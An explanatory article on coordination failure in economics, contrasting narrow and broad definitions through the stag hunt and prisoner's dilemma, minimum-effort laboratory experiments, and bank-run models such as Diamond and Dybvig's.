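# Coordination failure: which social problems the term covers and how broadly to use it

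## What the term means: narrow and broad definitions

A coordination failure occurs when people who decide separately end up with a bad outcome, although a better one was available to all of them. The term is used in economics and in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers disagree about how much it covers. Some use it only for situations in which people would choose the better option if they could count on others to do the same. Others apply it to almost any harm that arises because nobody decides for the group as a whole, including harms that each person has a selfish reason to add to.

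The simplest example of a coordination failure is two farmers with neighbouring plots who both sow late, though both would harvest more if they both sowed early. A farmer who sows early alone loses the seed, because the birds gather on the only sown field, so neither goes first. This example simplifies a story about the Indian village of Palanpur from *Allocation, Distribution, and Policy* (Bowles and Chen, 2025), a collection of worked problems in microeconomics. When Samuel Bowles visited and asked why the villagers did not agree to sow early together, a farmer answered, "If we knew how to do that we would not be poor."

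In two-person examples, the players stand in for a crowd with no ready way of making a binding agreement. Two real farmers could settle the matter by talking to each other. Bowles and Chen justify such examples with David Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people hardly can.

### Four payoffs and three games

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. When two players can each cooperate or defect (hold back), each player can get one of four payoffs. Both get R if they both cooperate and P if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. For the farmers, cooperating means sowing early. The numbers below come from Jean-Robert Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

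| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise. In one, both farmers sow early, and a farmer who switched to late would drop from 2 to 1. In the other, both sow late, and a farmer who switched to early would drop from 1 to 0. Both farmers do better in the first equilibrium, so it is Pareto-better than the second, meaning that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off.

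The general conditions are R > T, so that cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and P > S, so that defecting is the best reply to a defector. If R > P as well, the cooperative equilibrium is the better one, and the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Economists often call it an assurance game, a fitting name because the players lack assurance that others will cooperate.

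Now change one number. Let a player who defects against a cooperator get 3 instead of 1.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order is now T > R > P > S. Defecting is a dominant choice, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Joint defection is the only equilibrium left, although both players still prefer joint cooperation. Trust doesn't help, because even a player who felt certain that the other would cooperate would have a selfish reason to defect. Tyran calls this a cooperation problem and treats it as related to coordination problems but distinct from them.

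Swapping the payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection gives a third game.

| Deadlock | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, T > P > R > S. Defection is again dominant, but this time both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Game theorists find deadlock rather dull because self-interest and mutual benefit lead to the same outcome, but it matters for classifying real disputes. Joint defection is an equilibrium in all three games, so an observer who sees two parties refusing to cooperate cannot tell from their behaviour which game they are in. Both may want to cooperate but be afraid to do so alone, they may be exploiting each other, or they may be content with things as they are.

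The subject of a dispute also doesn't determine which game the parties are playing. Bowles and Chen pose a problem in which two regions, North and South, each choose whether to restrict emissions. If a region gains by emitting while the other restricts, and both prefer joint restriction to joint emission, the regions can be in a prisoner's dilemma. If a region would lose by being the only emitter, but would lose more by being the only one to restrict, they are in a stag hunt. They are in a game of chicken (T > R > S > P) if being the only one to restrict is bad but joint emission is worse. Without randomising, chicken has two equilibria. In each, one region restricts while the other emits, and neither equilibrium is better for both. To say which game applies, one has to argue about the payoffs, which depend on economics, politics and climate science.

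Everything so far depends on the word "alone" in the definition of equilibrium. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought Nash's concept "too individualistic" for that reason; Nash is supposed to have replied that it was the American way. Bowles and Chen, who relate the anecdote, point out that if all the players could change course at once, no group would ever stay in an equilibrium that was worse for all of them. Their model of Palanpur, in which five farmers choose when to sow, shows how many people may have to move together. A farmer who sows early gets 1 for each other farmer who also sows early, while one who sows late gets 2, plus a quarter for each other farmer who sows early. If all sow late, each gets 2, and if all sow early, each gets 4. A farmer who switches to early sowing alone gets nothing. Three who switch together get 2 each, the same as before. Four get 3 each,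 and the fifth then gains by following. A family or a circle of friends could therefore move the village out of the poorer equilibrium, provided it had four members who could rely on one another.

### The narrow definition: stuck in the worse of two equilibria

On the narrow definition, a coordination failure occurs when people are in one equilibrium but another would be better for everyone. Tyran defines it this way and adds two distinctions that other writers often omit.

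He separates coordination failure from miscoordination, in which the players fail to reach any equilibrium, as when one farmer sows early, the other sows late, and birds eat the seed. People call that a failure to coordinate in ordinary speech, but it need not last, since at least one farmer will want to change their choice. A coordination failure in his sense can last indefinitely, because everyone is making the best reply to everyone else. He attributes it to strategic uncertainty, meaning that the players do not know what the others will do, and not to a conflict of interest. On this account, a prisoner's dilemma cannot be a coordination failure, however bad its result.

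The narrow sense became established in macroeconomics through work on recessions. In the early 1980s several economists, including John Bryant, Peter Diamond, Oliver Hart and Martin Weitzman, built models in which an economy could settle at a low level of activity even though everyone was rational and wages and prices were free to adjust. The models looked quite different, but Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, identified two features that they shared.

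Spillovers occur when what I do changes your payoff. Strategic complementarity means that when others do more of something, my own best choice is to do more of it too. If V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff to a person who chooses effort eᵢ when everybody else chooses e, spillovers are positive when V rises with e, and there is strategic complementarity when a rise in e raises the marginal return to eᵢ. Cooper and John prove that strategic complementarity is necessary for more than one symmetric equilibrium (one in which everyone chooses the same effort). It is not sufficient, because a person's best effort must also rise at least one-for-one with everybody else's somewhere along the range. If the response is always weaker than that, a slump in confidence fades out and the economy returns to its single equilibrium. Where there are several equilibria and spillovers are positive throughout, everyone prefers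 the equilibria with more effort.

Diamond's model, in Cooper and John's simplified version, shows the mechanism. Each person can produce a good at some cost, but can benefit from it only by swapping it with another producer, and untraded goods perish. Producing is wasted effort if nobody else produces, because there is nobody to trade with. If everybody else produces, a partner is certain to turn up, and producing is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the value of the good received. Both situations sustain themselves. The idle and busy economies have the same skills, tastes and production costs, and differ only in what people expect.

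Cooper and John reserve the term for this pattern of "multiple, Pareto-ranked equilibria", and macroeconomists still use it that way. For example, *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) presents a quantitative theory of business cycles in which multiple equilibria arise because firms want to produce more when other firms do.

With positive spillovers, the model behind the 1988 result contains both of the problems that the narrow definition is meant to separate. Even the best equilibrium generally falls short of what people could achieve by acting together, so an economy in a slump can be below its potential for two reasons. One is that it is in the low equilibrium rather than the high one, which would change if everyone came to expect the high one. The other is the gap between the high equilibrium and the joint optimum. A change in expectations would not close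 that gap because, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each person at the joint optimum would gain by doing a little less.

### The broad definition: any jointly worse result of separate choices

On the broad definition, a coordination failure is any result of separate decisions that is worse for everyone than some feasible alternative, whether or not that alternative is an equilibrium. Bowles and Chen's glossary defines the term similarly, as any outcome of non-cooperative interaction (interaction without binding agreements) that is worse for at least one of the people involved and better for none. The entry omits the comparison, so the reader has to add "than some other outcome they could have reached". It is also slightly broader than "worse for everyone", since it requires only that one person is worse off and nobody is better off.

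Bowles and Chen use the term broadly. Their chapter *Coordination Failures: A Taxonomy* covers overfishing, tax competition between countries, conspicuous consumption and residential segregation. In the overfishing example, two fishers can each work four hours or nine. Working nine hours is each fisher's dominant strategy, but both would be better off if they both worked four. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and Bowles and Chen call it a coordination failure. They also define the tragedy of the commons, the ruin of a shared resource by its users, as a coordination problem in which people follow their dominant strategies.

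The same chapter includes segregation, and a model of it much earlier in the book fits even the strictest version of the narrow definition. Twelve houses stand in a ring, with six households from each of two groups. Every household most prefers one neighbour from each group but will accept two from its own. Households unhappy with their neighbours can swap places. If each group fills half the ring, nobody is unhappy enough to swap, so the pattern stays. If the groups alternated in pairs, every household would have the neighbours it likes best, and nobody would want to move then either. Most households would gain and none would lose. The model therefore has two equilibria, one Pareto-better than the other, whereas the fishers would overfish whatever they expected of each other.

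So the broad sense covers both a problem that assurance would solve and one that it would not. Bowles and Chen recognize the difference but group their cases together because all involve what economists call an uncompensated external effect, a cost or benefit to others that the person causing it neither pays for nor gets paid for. Their taxonomy sorts the cases by whether the effect is good or bad, and by whether people's actions are complements (your doing more makes me want to do more) or substitutes (your doing more makes me want to do less). Cooper and John showed that multiple symmetric equilibria require complementarity, so failures in the narrow sense can occur only among the complements, at least when the players are alike. Readers who meet the term outside the textbook don't get this taxonomy with it.

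Even a careful writer can move from the narrow sense to the broad one without arguing for it, by quoting a respectable definition. Bryant (1996), in a chapter on what he calls team coordination failure, borrows a definition from the economist Leigh Tesfatsion, on which a coordination failure occurs when people miss out on mutual gains from a feasible change by all of them because no individual has an incentive to change alone. Cooper and John use almost the same words, but just after stating that there are several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Without that condition, the definition also fits the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would benefit if all changed but nobody gains by changing alone.

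Political scientists use the term for vote splitting, in which two candidates from the same side both run, divide their supporters, and lose to the opponent most of those supporters like least. Even if both candidates would rather withdraw than see the opponent win, each may prefer that the other withdraw, so this case is closer to the game of chicken than to the farmers' case.

Which of the definitions serves better depends on what one wants from the word, and comparing actual cases is the way to find out.

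### How sure a player has to be

In a stag hunt, sensible people can miss the better equilibrium, even though it is available, because anyone who cooperates when the others don't ends up worse off than if they hadn't cooperated.

Bowles and Chen work this out for a game they call Plant or Steal. Each of two farmers can plant a crop, or plant nothing and try to steal the other's at harvest. If both plant, each gets 1. If one plants and the other steals, the planter gets −1 and the thief gets 0.5. If both try to steal, there is nothing to take and each gets 0. In the letters used above, R = 1, S = −1, T = 0.5 and P = 0. Since R > T, P > S and R > P, this is a stag hunt.

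Suppose a farmer thinks the other will plant with probability p. Planting then pays 1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which averages out at 2p − 1. Stealing pays 0.5 with probability p and otherwise nothing, an average of p/2. Planting is the better bet only if

2p − 1 ≥ p/2, that is, p ≥ 2/3.

A farmer who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the neighbour will plant should not plant, because that chance is too low to justify risking the crop. The farmer is neither greedy nor confused, and knows that both would do best if both planted.

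For any stag hunt the threshold is

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

A player loses P − S by cooperating with someone who defects, and R − T by defecting against someone who cooperates. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more confident a player must be that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. With Tyran's numbers for the stag hunt, both losses equal 1, so the threshold is one half. For the five farmers of Palanpur, the threshold is again two thirds, if each farmer thinks every other farmer is equally likely to sow early.

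John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways an equilibrium can be attractive. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than every other equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy pays more on average for a player who thinks the other's two choices are equally likely. Joint planting is payoff-dominant, but joint stealing is risk-dominant because at p = 1/2 stealing pays 0.25 on average and planting pays 0. The two criteria select different equilibria whenever the threshold p* is above one half.

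Theorists have struggled to say whether rational players should choose the payoff-dominant or the risk-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten first favoured payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later switched to risk dominance. Models of large populations mostly support his later view. If people usually choose the best reply to what they see around them but occasionally make mistakes, the population ends up almost always at the risk-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become rare. If people instead copy whoever is doing well, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can prevail. The theory therefore gives the conditions under which failure is the safe choice for each member of a group, but it does not by itself predict that the group will fail.

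### Ignorance of the facts and strategic uncertainty

The villagers of Palanpur already know that sowing early gives a bigger harvest, but they have no reason to believe that enough others will sow early in the same season. Not knowing what others will do is called strategic uncertainty, and a person can face it even while knowing every fact about the world and every player's payoffs.

A coordination failure differs from an information failure, which is a harm that would end if people held correct beliefs about the facts while their incentives stayed the same. Imagine a village without birds, where farmers sow late because they wrongly believe that early seed rots. Each farmer's harvest depends only on that farmer's own choice, so the agronomist could solve the problem by correcting the belief one household at a time. The two problems can also occur together. If Palanpur had both the birds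 and the false belief, correcting the belief would be necessary, but it would not by itself change when farmers sowed, because the birds would still deter them from sowing early.

Beliefs about other people fall somewhere between the two. Other people's preferences are part of the payoffs, so they are facts that someone can be mistaken about. Their actions are not settled in advance in the same way, because they depend on what people expect, which depends in turn on what they think everyone else expects. Tyran notes that an event with no bearing on the economy can therefore move it from one equilibrium to another, as long as people believe that others will react to the event. Economists call such events sunspots. He adds that a leading indicator of the business cycle might be accurate only because people trust it.

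This makes coordination failure hard to demonstrate outside a laboratory. An economy with low activity might be in the worse of two equilibria, or its only equilibrium might be a poor one, and researchers can't directly observe the expectations that would distinguish the two cases. According to Tyran, economists dispute how far the theory explains the standard examples, from bank runs to underdevelopment, because it is difficult to test in the field. Many of them turned to experiments for that reason.

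### Three questions for any case

The definitions above reduce to three questions that one can put to any supposed coordination failure:

1. Is there an alternative that everyone prefers?
2. If all expected it, would each comply out of self-interest?
3. Would correct beliefs about the facts end the harm by themselves?

| Situation | Alternative everyone prefers? | Each complies if all expect it? | Correct beliefs enough? |
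|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both defecting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | No |
| Information failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock, or a conflict over who gets what | No | Does not arise | No |

Only the top row is a coordination failure in the narrow sense. The broad definition also includes the prisoner's dilemma and, read literally, some information failures.

Whether everyone prefers an alternative depends on who is counted. Two firms in a price war would both be glad to end it, but their customers would not. Compensation can also change the answer. A reform that leaves some people worse off is a distributive conflict, but it may be better for everyone if it includes a payment to the losers. The reform with compensation is a different proposal, and someone has to be willing to fund it.

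By penalizing defection, a treaty or a law can turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem that still has to be solved. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, anyone who defects against a cooperator has 2 subtracted from their payoff. T falls from 3 to 1, which turns the game back into the original stag hunt. Players no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator, but joint defection is still an equilibrium, and players who expect each other to defect will stay there.

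When it comes to beliefs, the words "by themselves" matter most, because a public announcement both informs people and lets each of them see that the others have been informed. If a village starts sowing early after a meeting about crop yields, the villagers may have changed because of what they learned about crops or because they saw their neighbours nodding. To find out which, one would have to give each household the same facts in private and see whether anyone sowed early.

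## The minimum-effort experiment: players who want the same outcome and miss it

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so nobody has to guess whether a better equilibrium exists. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a stag hunt with many players. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and repeated this for ten rounds without talking. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number chosen, and usually nothing else.

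The number stands for effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, compares the game to a team whose output depends on its least active member, so any effort above that level is wasted. The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, and each could earn about $6 to $35 in a typical two-hour session.

### What each choice pays

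If a player chooses e, and the lowest choice in the group (the player's own included) is m, the player earns, in dollars,

0.20m − 0.10e + 0.60.

If everyone chooses 7, each earns 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 gets 0.20 − 0.70 + 0.60 = 0.10. Part of the payoff table looks like this:

| Own choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
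|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | 0.70 |

Any outcome in which all the players choose the same number is an equilibrium. Suppose they all choose 4. A player who goes up to 5 pays 10 cents more for effort and leaves the minimum at 4. A player who goes down to 3 saves 10 cents on effort but also lowers the minimum, which costs 20. Either way the player loses 10 cents, and the same arithmetic applies at every level from 1 to 7. If the choices differ, anyone above the minimum would have done better by matching it. So the game has exactly seven equilibria in which nobody randomises, and each pays every player 10 cents more than the one below it.

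The risk of choosing 7 grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays 1.30 if all of them choose 7 and 0.10 if any does not, while choosing 1 pays 0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 is at least as good a bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. With one other player, the player has to be 50 per cent sure of that person, but with 15 others who decide independently, the player has to be about 95 per cent sure of each of them.

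### What the players did

According to Crawford, players' first choices varied widely, but later choices fell fast. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the players chose 1, and the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups.

Van Huyck and his colleagues then removed the 10-cent charge per unit of effort for some of the same groups, so choosing 7 could no longer lose anyone money. In the first round without the charge, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. When the experimenters brought the charge back, players lowered their choices again, even though they had just seen the minimum rise, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing 1.

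Crawford takes the free rounds as evidence that the players understood their incentives, and that strategic uncertainty had led them to choose lower numbers when effort was costly. That seems right for most players, but 16 per cent, or two or three people in a group of fifteen, did not at first choose 7 even when it could not hurt them. Perhaps they misread the table, were experimenting, or didn't much care. One such person is enough to reduce the earnings of everybody who chose 7, so a player who doubted the rest of the group was not foolish.

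Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people played together throughout, 90 per cent were choosing 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices drifted with no clear trend. A player with a fixed partner has a reason to accept a loss for a round or two by choosing 7, because the partner may follow and both will then gain for the rest of the session. If partners change every round, the benefit goes to whoever plays with that partner next.

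Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, repeated the game with the same payoff table and groups of nine. About 80 per cent of their players chose 7 in the first round, but if each of eight other people has an 80 per cent chance of choosing 7, the chance that all eight do so is only about 17 per cent. In three of the four groups somebody chose 1 straight away, choices fell, and none of the four finished with a majority at 7. Average earnings over the eight rounds were between $4.23 and $4.90 a head, depending on the group, which was less than the $5.60 each player would have earned if everyone had chosen 1 from the start.

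Nobody in this game has a reason to exploit anyone else. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure the others will choose 7 earns most by choosing 7 too. The experimenters also explained the payoffs to all the players together, so everyone knew the rules of the game. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the players as "uncertain only about each other's strategy choices". The phrase has to be read a little broadly, since what other people will do depends on whether they have understood the payoff table and how they feel about risk. Still, if every player had been sure the others would choose 7, nothing would have stopped the group from doing so.

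### Letting the players talk

If doubt about the others causes the failure, even an unenforceable promise might prevent it. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested this with two-player games. In one, the risky option paid 1,000 points if both players took it and nothing if only one did, while the safe option always paid 800. A player therefore had to be 80 per cent sure that the other would take the risk before taking it too. Without messages, pairs regularly missed the better equilibrium. Letting one player in each pair announce an intention prevented some of these failures, and letting both do so prevented all of them.

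Talk helped less reliably in another of their games, which added a cooperative option that no purely self-interested player would take. Pairs played the best equilibrium more often when one player sent messages, but messages from both did not always reduce the failures.

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to doubt that such messages should work. In the minimum-effort game, a player who plans to choose 4 loses nothing if the others choose 7, and may gain if they raise their choices from below 4. So the player might as well announce 7 whatever the plan is. The listeners know this, so the announcement doesn't tell them what the player will choose.

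Blume and Ortmann tested the objection with eight more groups of nine. Before each round, every player announced the number from 1 to 7 they intended to choose, and everyone saw how many people had announced each number. Six of the eight groups finished with a majority at 7, while none of the four silent groups did. In the first round, 86 per cent of those who announced 7 went on to choose it. The messages made no detectable difference to first-round choices, but they helped in later rounds, when players could use each new set of messages to try again to reach 7. In the two groups that failed, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number, as one would expect from Aumann's argument.

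These results are encouraging but a bit less decisive than they seem. Twelve groups is a small sample. A majority choosing 7 also does not guarantee the top payoff, because the lowest choice sets everyone's pay. One group with messages earned the full $10.40 per player, but another averaged $3.90, less than any group without messages.

### Raising the reward for a while

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, asked how a group that has already failed can recover. In the working-paper version, Brandts and Cooper (2004) had students play the employees of a firm, four to a firm, who each put 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort into their week. Each earned

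200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the firm),

where B is a bonus rate that the experimenters set. For the first ten rounds B was 6. Four employees at 0 hours then earned 200 points each and four at 40 hours earned 240, but someone who worked 40 hours while another did nothing earned 0. That is a large risk for a small gain, and most of the firms sank. The lowest effort was zero in 71 per cent of the observations from those rounds, although a small minority of firms climbed to 40.

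The experimenters then raised the bonus in most of the firms, to 8, 10 or 14. Effort rose, but large increases worked no better than small ones, even though employees need less confidence in one another when the bonus is larger. At a bonus of 6, an employee considering a move from 0 hours to 10 has to be 94 per cent sure that each of the three others will also work 10. At 14, this falls to about 71 per cent (the working paper gives 76, apparently an arithmetic error). When the experimenters later cut the bonus, even back to 6, effort mostly stayed up. Stopping and restarting the game with the bonus unchanged did not help.

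Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus mattered mainly as a signal. Everyone in the firm saw it rise at the same time, and almost everyone responded by working more, so each player had reason to expect the others to do the same. High effort persisted, which fits the narrow definition of a coordination failure well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player would go back to defecting once the extra reward ended. Here high effort was already an equilibrium at the old bonus, and the firms only had to reach it. A rise had less effect the longer a firm had been stuck, but it still had some.

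Free effort did not have the same lasting effect on the Texas groups, which dropped to the lowest effort level as soon as effort cost something again. Group size probably explains part of the difference, since it is easier to rely on four people than on fifteen. Another likely reason is that choosing 7 when effort is free gives the others no evidence of what a player will choose when it isn't. The employees in the firms paid for their effort even at the highest bonus, so they had seen one another take a risk. They could also see all four effort levels after each round, so they knew if three people had moved up and one had not. In related work by the same researchers, firms whose employees saw only the minimum recovered much less often.

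### How much depends on the design

The collapse in large, silent groups is one of the more reliable findings in experimental economics. Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, a survey of this literature, list several teams who reproduced it with the original payoff table and groups of 6 to 14. But they find that small changes to the set-up can eliminate it.

The cost of effort is one such change. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) summarizes a two-player version by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which each player picks an effort from 110 to 170 and earns the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own. Any effort level that both players choose is an equilibrium whether c is 0.1 or 0.9, so a list of the equilibria would not have predicted that players would behave differently in the two cases. When c was 0.1, an extra unit of effort was worth the risk if it had a 10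 per cent chance of raising the minimum, and players reached 170. When c was 0.9, the chance had to be 90 per cent, and about half of the choices were 110.

The outcome also depends on how the group's result is defined. In a second experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid groups of nine according to the median choice, which one player's low choice cannot pull down. Each group stayed at its first median, which was high in some groups and low in others. As Devetag and Ortmann point out, the penalties for deviating from the group's result also differed between the experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the median.

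Other researchers in their survey got groups to do better by giving them more rounds at lower stakes, so players risked little money by trying a high number. Roberto Weber started with small groups and slowly added players who knew the group's record. High effort could continue as the groups grew. Frederick Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio had people play 75 two-player stag hunts with different payoffs each time. By the last ten rounds, about 90 per cent of choices were for the better equilibrium, even in games where the safe option was the better bet against an unpredictable partner.

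Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Most of the changes that reduce it, such as letting players talk, repeat the game and watch one another, make the experiment more like ordinary life. On this view, the textbook result occurs because the experiment removes the means people normally use to coordinate.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the laboratory to ordinary life. Nine students can read one another's intentions on a screen, but a whole country's depositors or farmers cannot, and nobody ran these games with thousands of people. But the minimum rule also makes the games harsher than many real problems, because one person can spoil the result for everyone. In the Palanpur model, by contrast, four farmers who sow early do better than before even if the fifth never joins them.

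*Do we all coordinate in the long run?* notes that economists use this game to study bank runs, business cycles, poor countries and badly run firms. In these cases, someone first has to show that the payoffs form a stag hunt, whereas the experimenters in Texas guaranteed that all the players would be better off at 7 and told them so. The experiment shows that doubt alone can keep people from an outcome they all want, but not how often it does. Devetag and Ortmann accept that a survey of experiments can hardly settle how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to measure the group sizes, costs and rewards in real cases and run their games within those ranges, which experimenters in this field had barely begun to do.

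## Bank runs: panic or bad assets

In a bank run, depositors rush to take their money out because they expect the bank to fail. Economists often cite runs as a real-life coordination failure, but the description fits only if the bank would have survived had everyone stayed. If the money was already gone, the depositors who ran were right that the bank would fail, and staying would not have brought the money back.

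Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, traces runs to a mismatch between deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and the loans they fund, which the bank cannot sell quickly at a high price. Even a well-managed bank therefore can't pay all its depositors at once.

### A hundred depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of a run on a healthy bank. (This is Douglas Diamond, not the Peter Diamond whose trading model helped establish the narrow definition.)

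A hundred people each deposit 1, and the bank invests the 100. Each unit invested is worth 1 if the bank sells it early and 1.5 if the bank holds it to the end. Twenty depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. Someone who invested alone would get 1 if they needed the money early and 1.5 otherwise.

The bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait. If only the 20 withdraw, it sells 22 units to pay them and keeps 78, which grow to 117. The other 80 depositors get about 1.46 each. In effect, the bank insures depositors against having to withdraw early, since those who do gain 0.10 each while the rest give up about 0.04. The average return falls slightly, from 1.40 to 1.39, but people who dislike risk enough will accept that.

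The same promise exposes the bank to a run. If all 100 depositors ask for 1.1, the bank needs 110 but can raise only 100 by selling everything. It pays people in the order they arrive, so the first 90 get 1.1 each, the next gets the remaining 1, and the last nine get nothing.

| Number who withdraw | Each withdrawer gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
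| 72 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.00 on average | nobody waits |

Both the top row and the bottom row are equilibria. When only the 20 withdraw, a patient depositor (one who can afford to wait) gets 1.46 by waiting and 1.10 by withdrawing. When everyone else withdraws, a patient depositor who waits gets nothing, while one who joins the queue has about a 90 per cent chance of full payment. Waiting is better if no more than 52 of the other 79 patient depositors withdraw, and withdrawing is better if 53 or more do. Withdrawing is therefore not a dominant choice, so a run of this kind is not a prisoner's dilemma, though writers sometimes describe it as one.

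No depositor does better in the run than without it, even at the front of the queue. Patient depositors get at most 1.10 instead of 1.46, and the 20 who need cash get at most 1.10, the same amount they would have received without a run. The run therefore meets the narrow definition of a coordination failure.

Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything could start the run, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots, because depositors will withdraw if they expect the others to. People may still use the bank if they think a run is unlikely enough. The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1.00 for early withdrawals, but then its depositors would be no better off than if they invested alone.

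### Insurance that never pays out

A bank can defend itself against a run by announcing that it will stop paying after the twentieth withdrawal, which bankers call suspending convertibility. Patient depositors then know that 78 units will stay invested whatever the others do, so they have no reason to hurry. The policy works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If 30 people need it one year, ten of them won't be able to withdraw.

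Government insurance avoids this difficulty because a government can tax people after seeing how many have withdrawn. Suppose again that 20 people need cash. In Diamond and Dybvig's scheme, if more than 20 withdraw, the government takes back 0.10 from each withdrawer and returns it to the bank, which leaves withdrawers with 1.00 and gives those who wait 1.50. A patient depositor now does better by waiting whatever the others do, so only the 20 withdraw and the government never collects the tax. Real deposit insurance guarantees deposits instead of taxing withdrawals, but it works similarly, because depositors who will get their money either way needn't care what the others do.

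The insurance costs nothing here if depositors believe in it, because they then have no reason to run and the bad equilibrium disappears. A private insurer would have to hold reserves to make the same promise credible, whereas a government can rely on its power to tax.

The result depends on the bank's assets being safe. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that insurance may affect how much risk bank managers take, and expect that it would have to come with regulation. Insurance in the United States covers deposits only up to a limit, and Dybvig said in an interview with the Olin Blog (2017) that complete insurance would be better.

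### A bank that has already lost the money

Diamond and Dybvig contrast their account with an older one from the economist Irving Fisher. In Fisher's account, depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes, and they want to withdraw their money before they lose more.

Now suppose that borrowers default and each of the bank's 100 units is worth only 0.8, whether the bank sells it now or later, so its assets are worth 80 in total. If only the 20 withdraw, they take 22, leaving about 0.73 for each of the others. If everybody runs, the first 72 get 1.10 each, the next gets 0.80, and the last 27 get nothing. A patient depositor therefore does better by withdrawing, whatever the others do.

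This run destroys no wealth, because the bank has 80 to hand out with or without it. The order of the queue only affects who gets the money. Once people know their places in the queue, those at the front would lose from an equal division, so the dispute is a distributive conflict. Lending the bank cash to meet withdrawals would not make up the missing 20. Someone would have to put in new money or accept the loss.

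### How weak a bank has to be

Many banks are neither perfectly sound nor plainly insolvent. Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't predict when such a bank will suffer a run, because it doesn't determine which of its two equilibria will occur. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, changed the model so that the bank's condition determines the equilibrium. They used the theory of global games, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin had developed for problems of this kind. In a global game, each player has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of some important fact.

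Suppose the fact is what the bank's investments will return if it holds them. In the example, if the return is below about 1.13, a patient depositor should withdraw even if all the other patient depositors wait, because less than 1.10 will be left for each of them. Take a depositor who estimates the return at just above 1.13. About half of the others probably have lower estimates and will withdraw, which is enough to make withdrawing the better choice for this depositor too. Someone with a slightly higher estimate can foresee that and also withdraws. The same reasoning applies to still higher estimates, including some at which the bank could pay everyone if they stayed.

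The reasoning stops if there is some level of strength at which nobody would run. Similar reasoning then works downwards from that level, and the two lines of reasoning meet at a single threshold. Depositors run if the bank looks weaker than the threshold and stay if it looks stronger.

A depositor right at the threshold regards every possible number of withdrawals by the others as about equally likely. If the return is the original 1.5 and the depositor cares only about the average payoff, waiting pays 1.06 and withdrawing pays 1.09. Waiting would be as good as withdrawing if the return were about 1.54. The bank in the example falls just short of that, although it could pay every patient depositor 1.46 if they all stayed. This calculation extends risk dominance, the test used to choose stealing over planting in the farmers' game, to many players.

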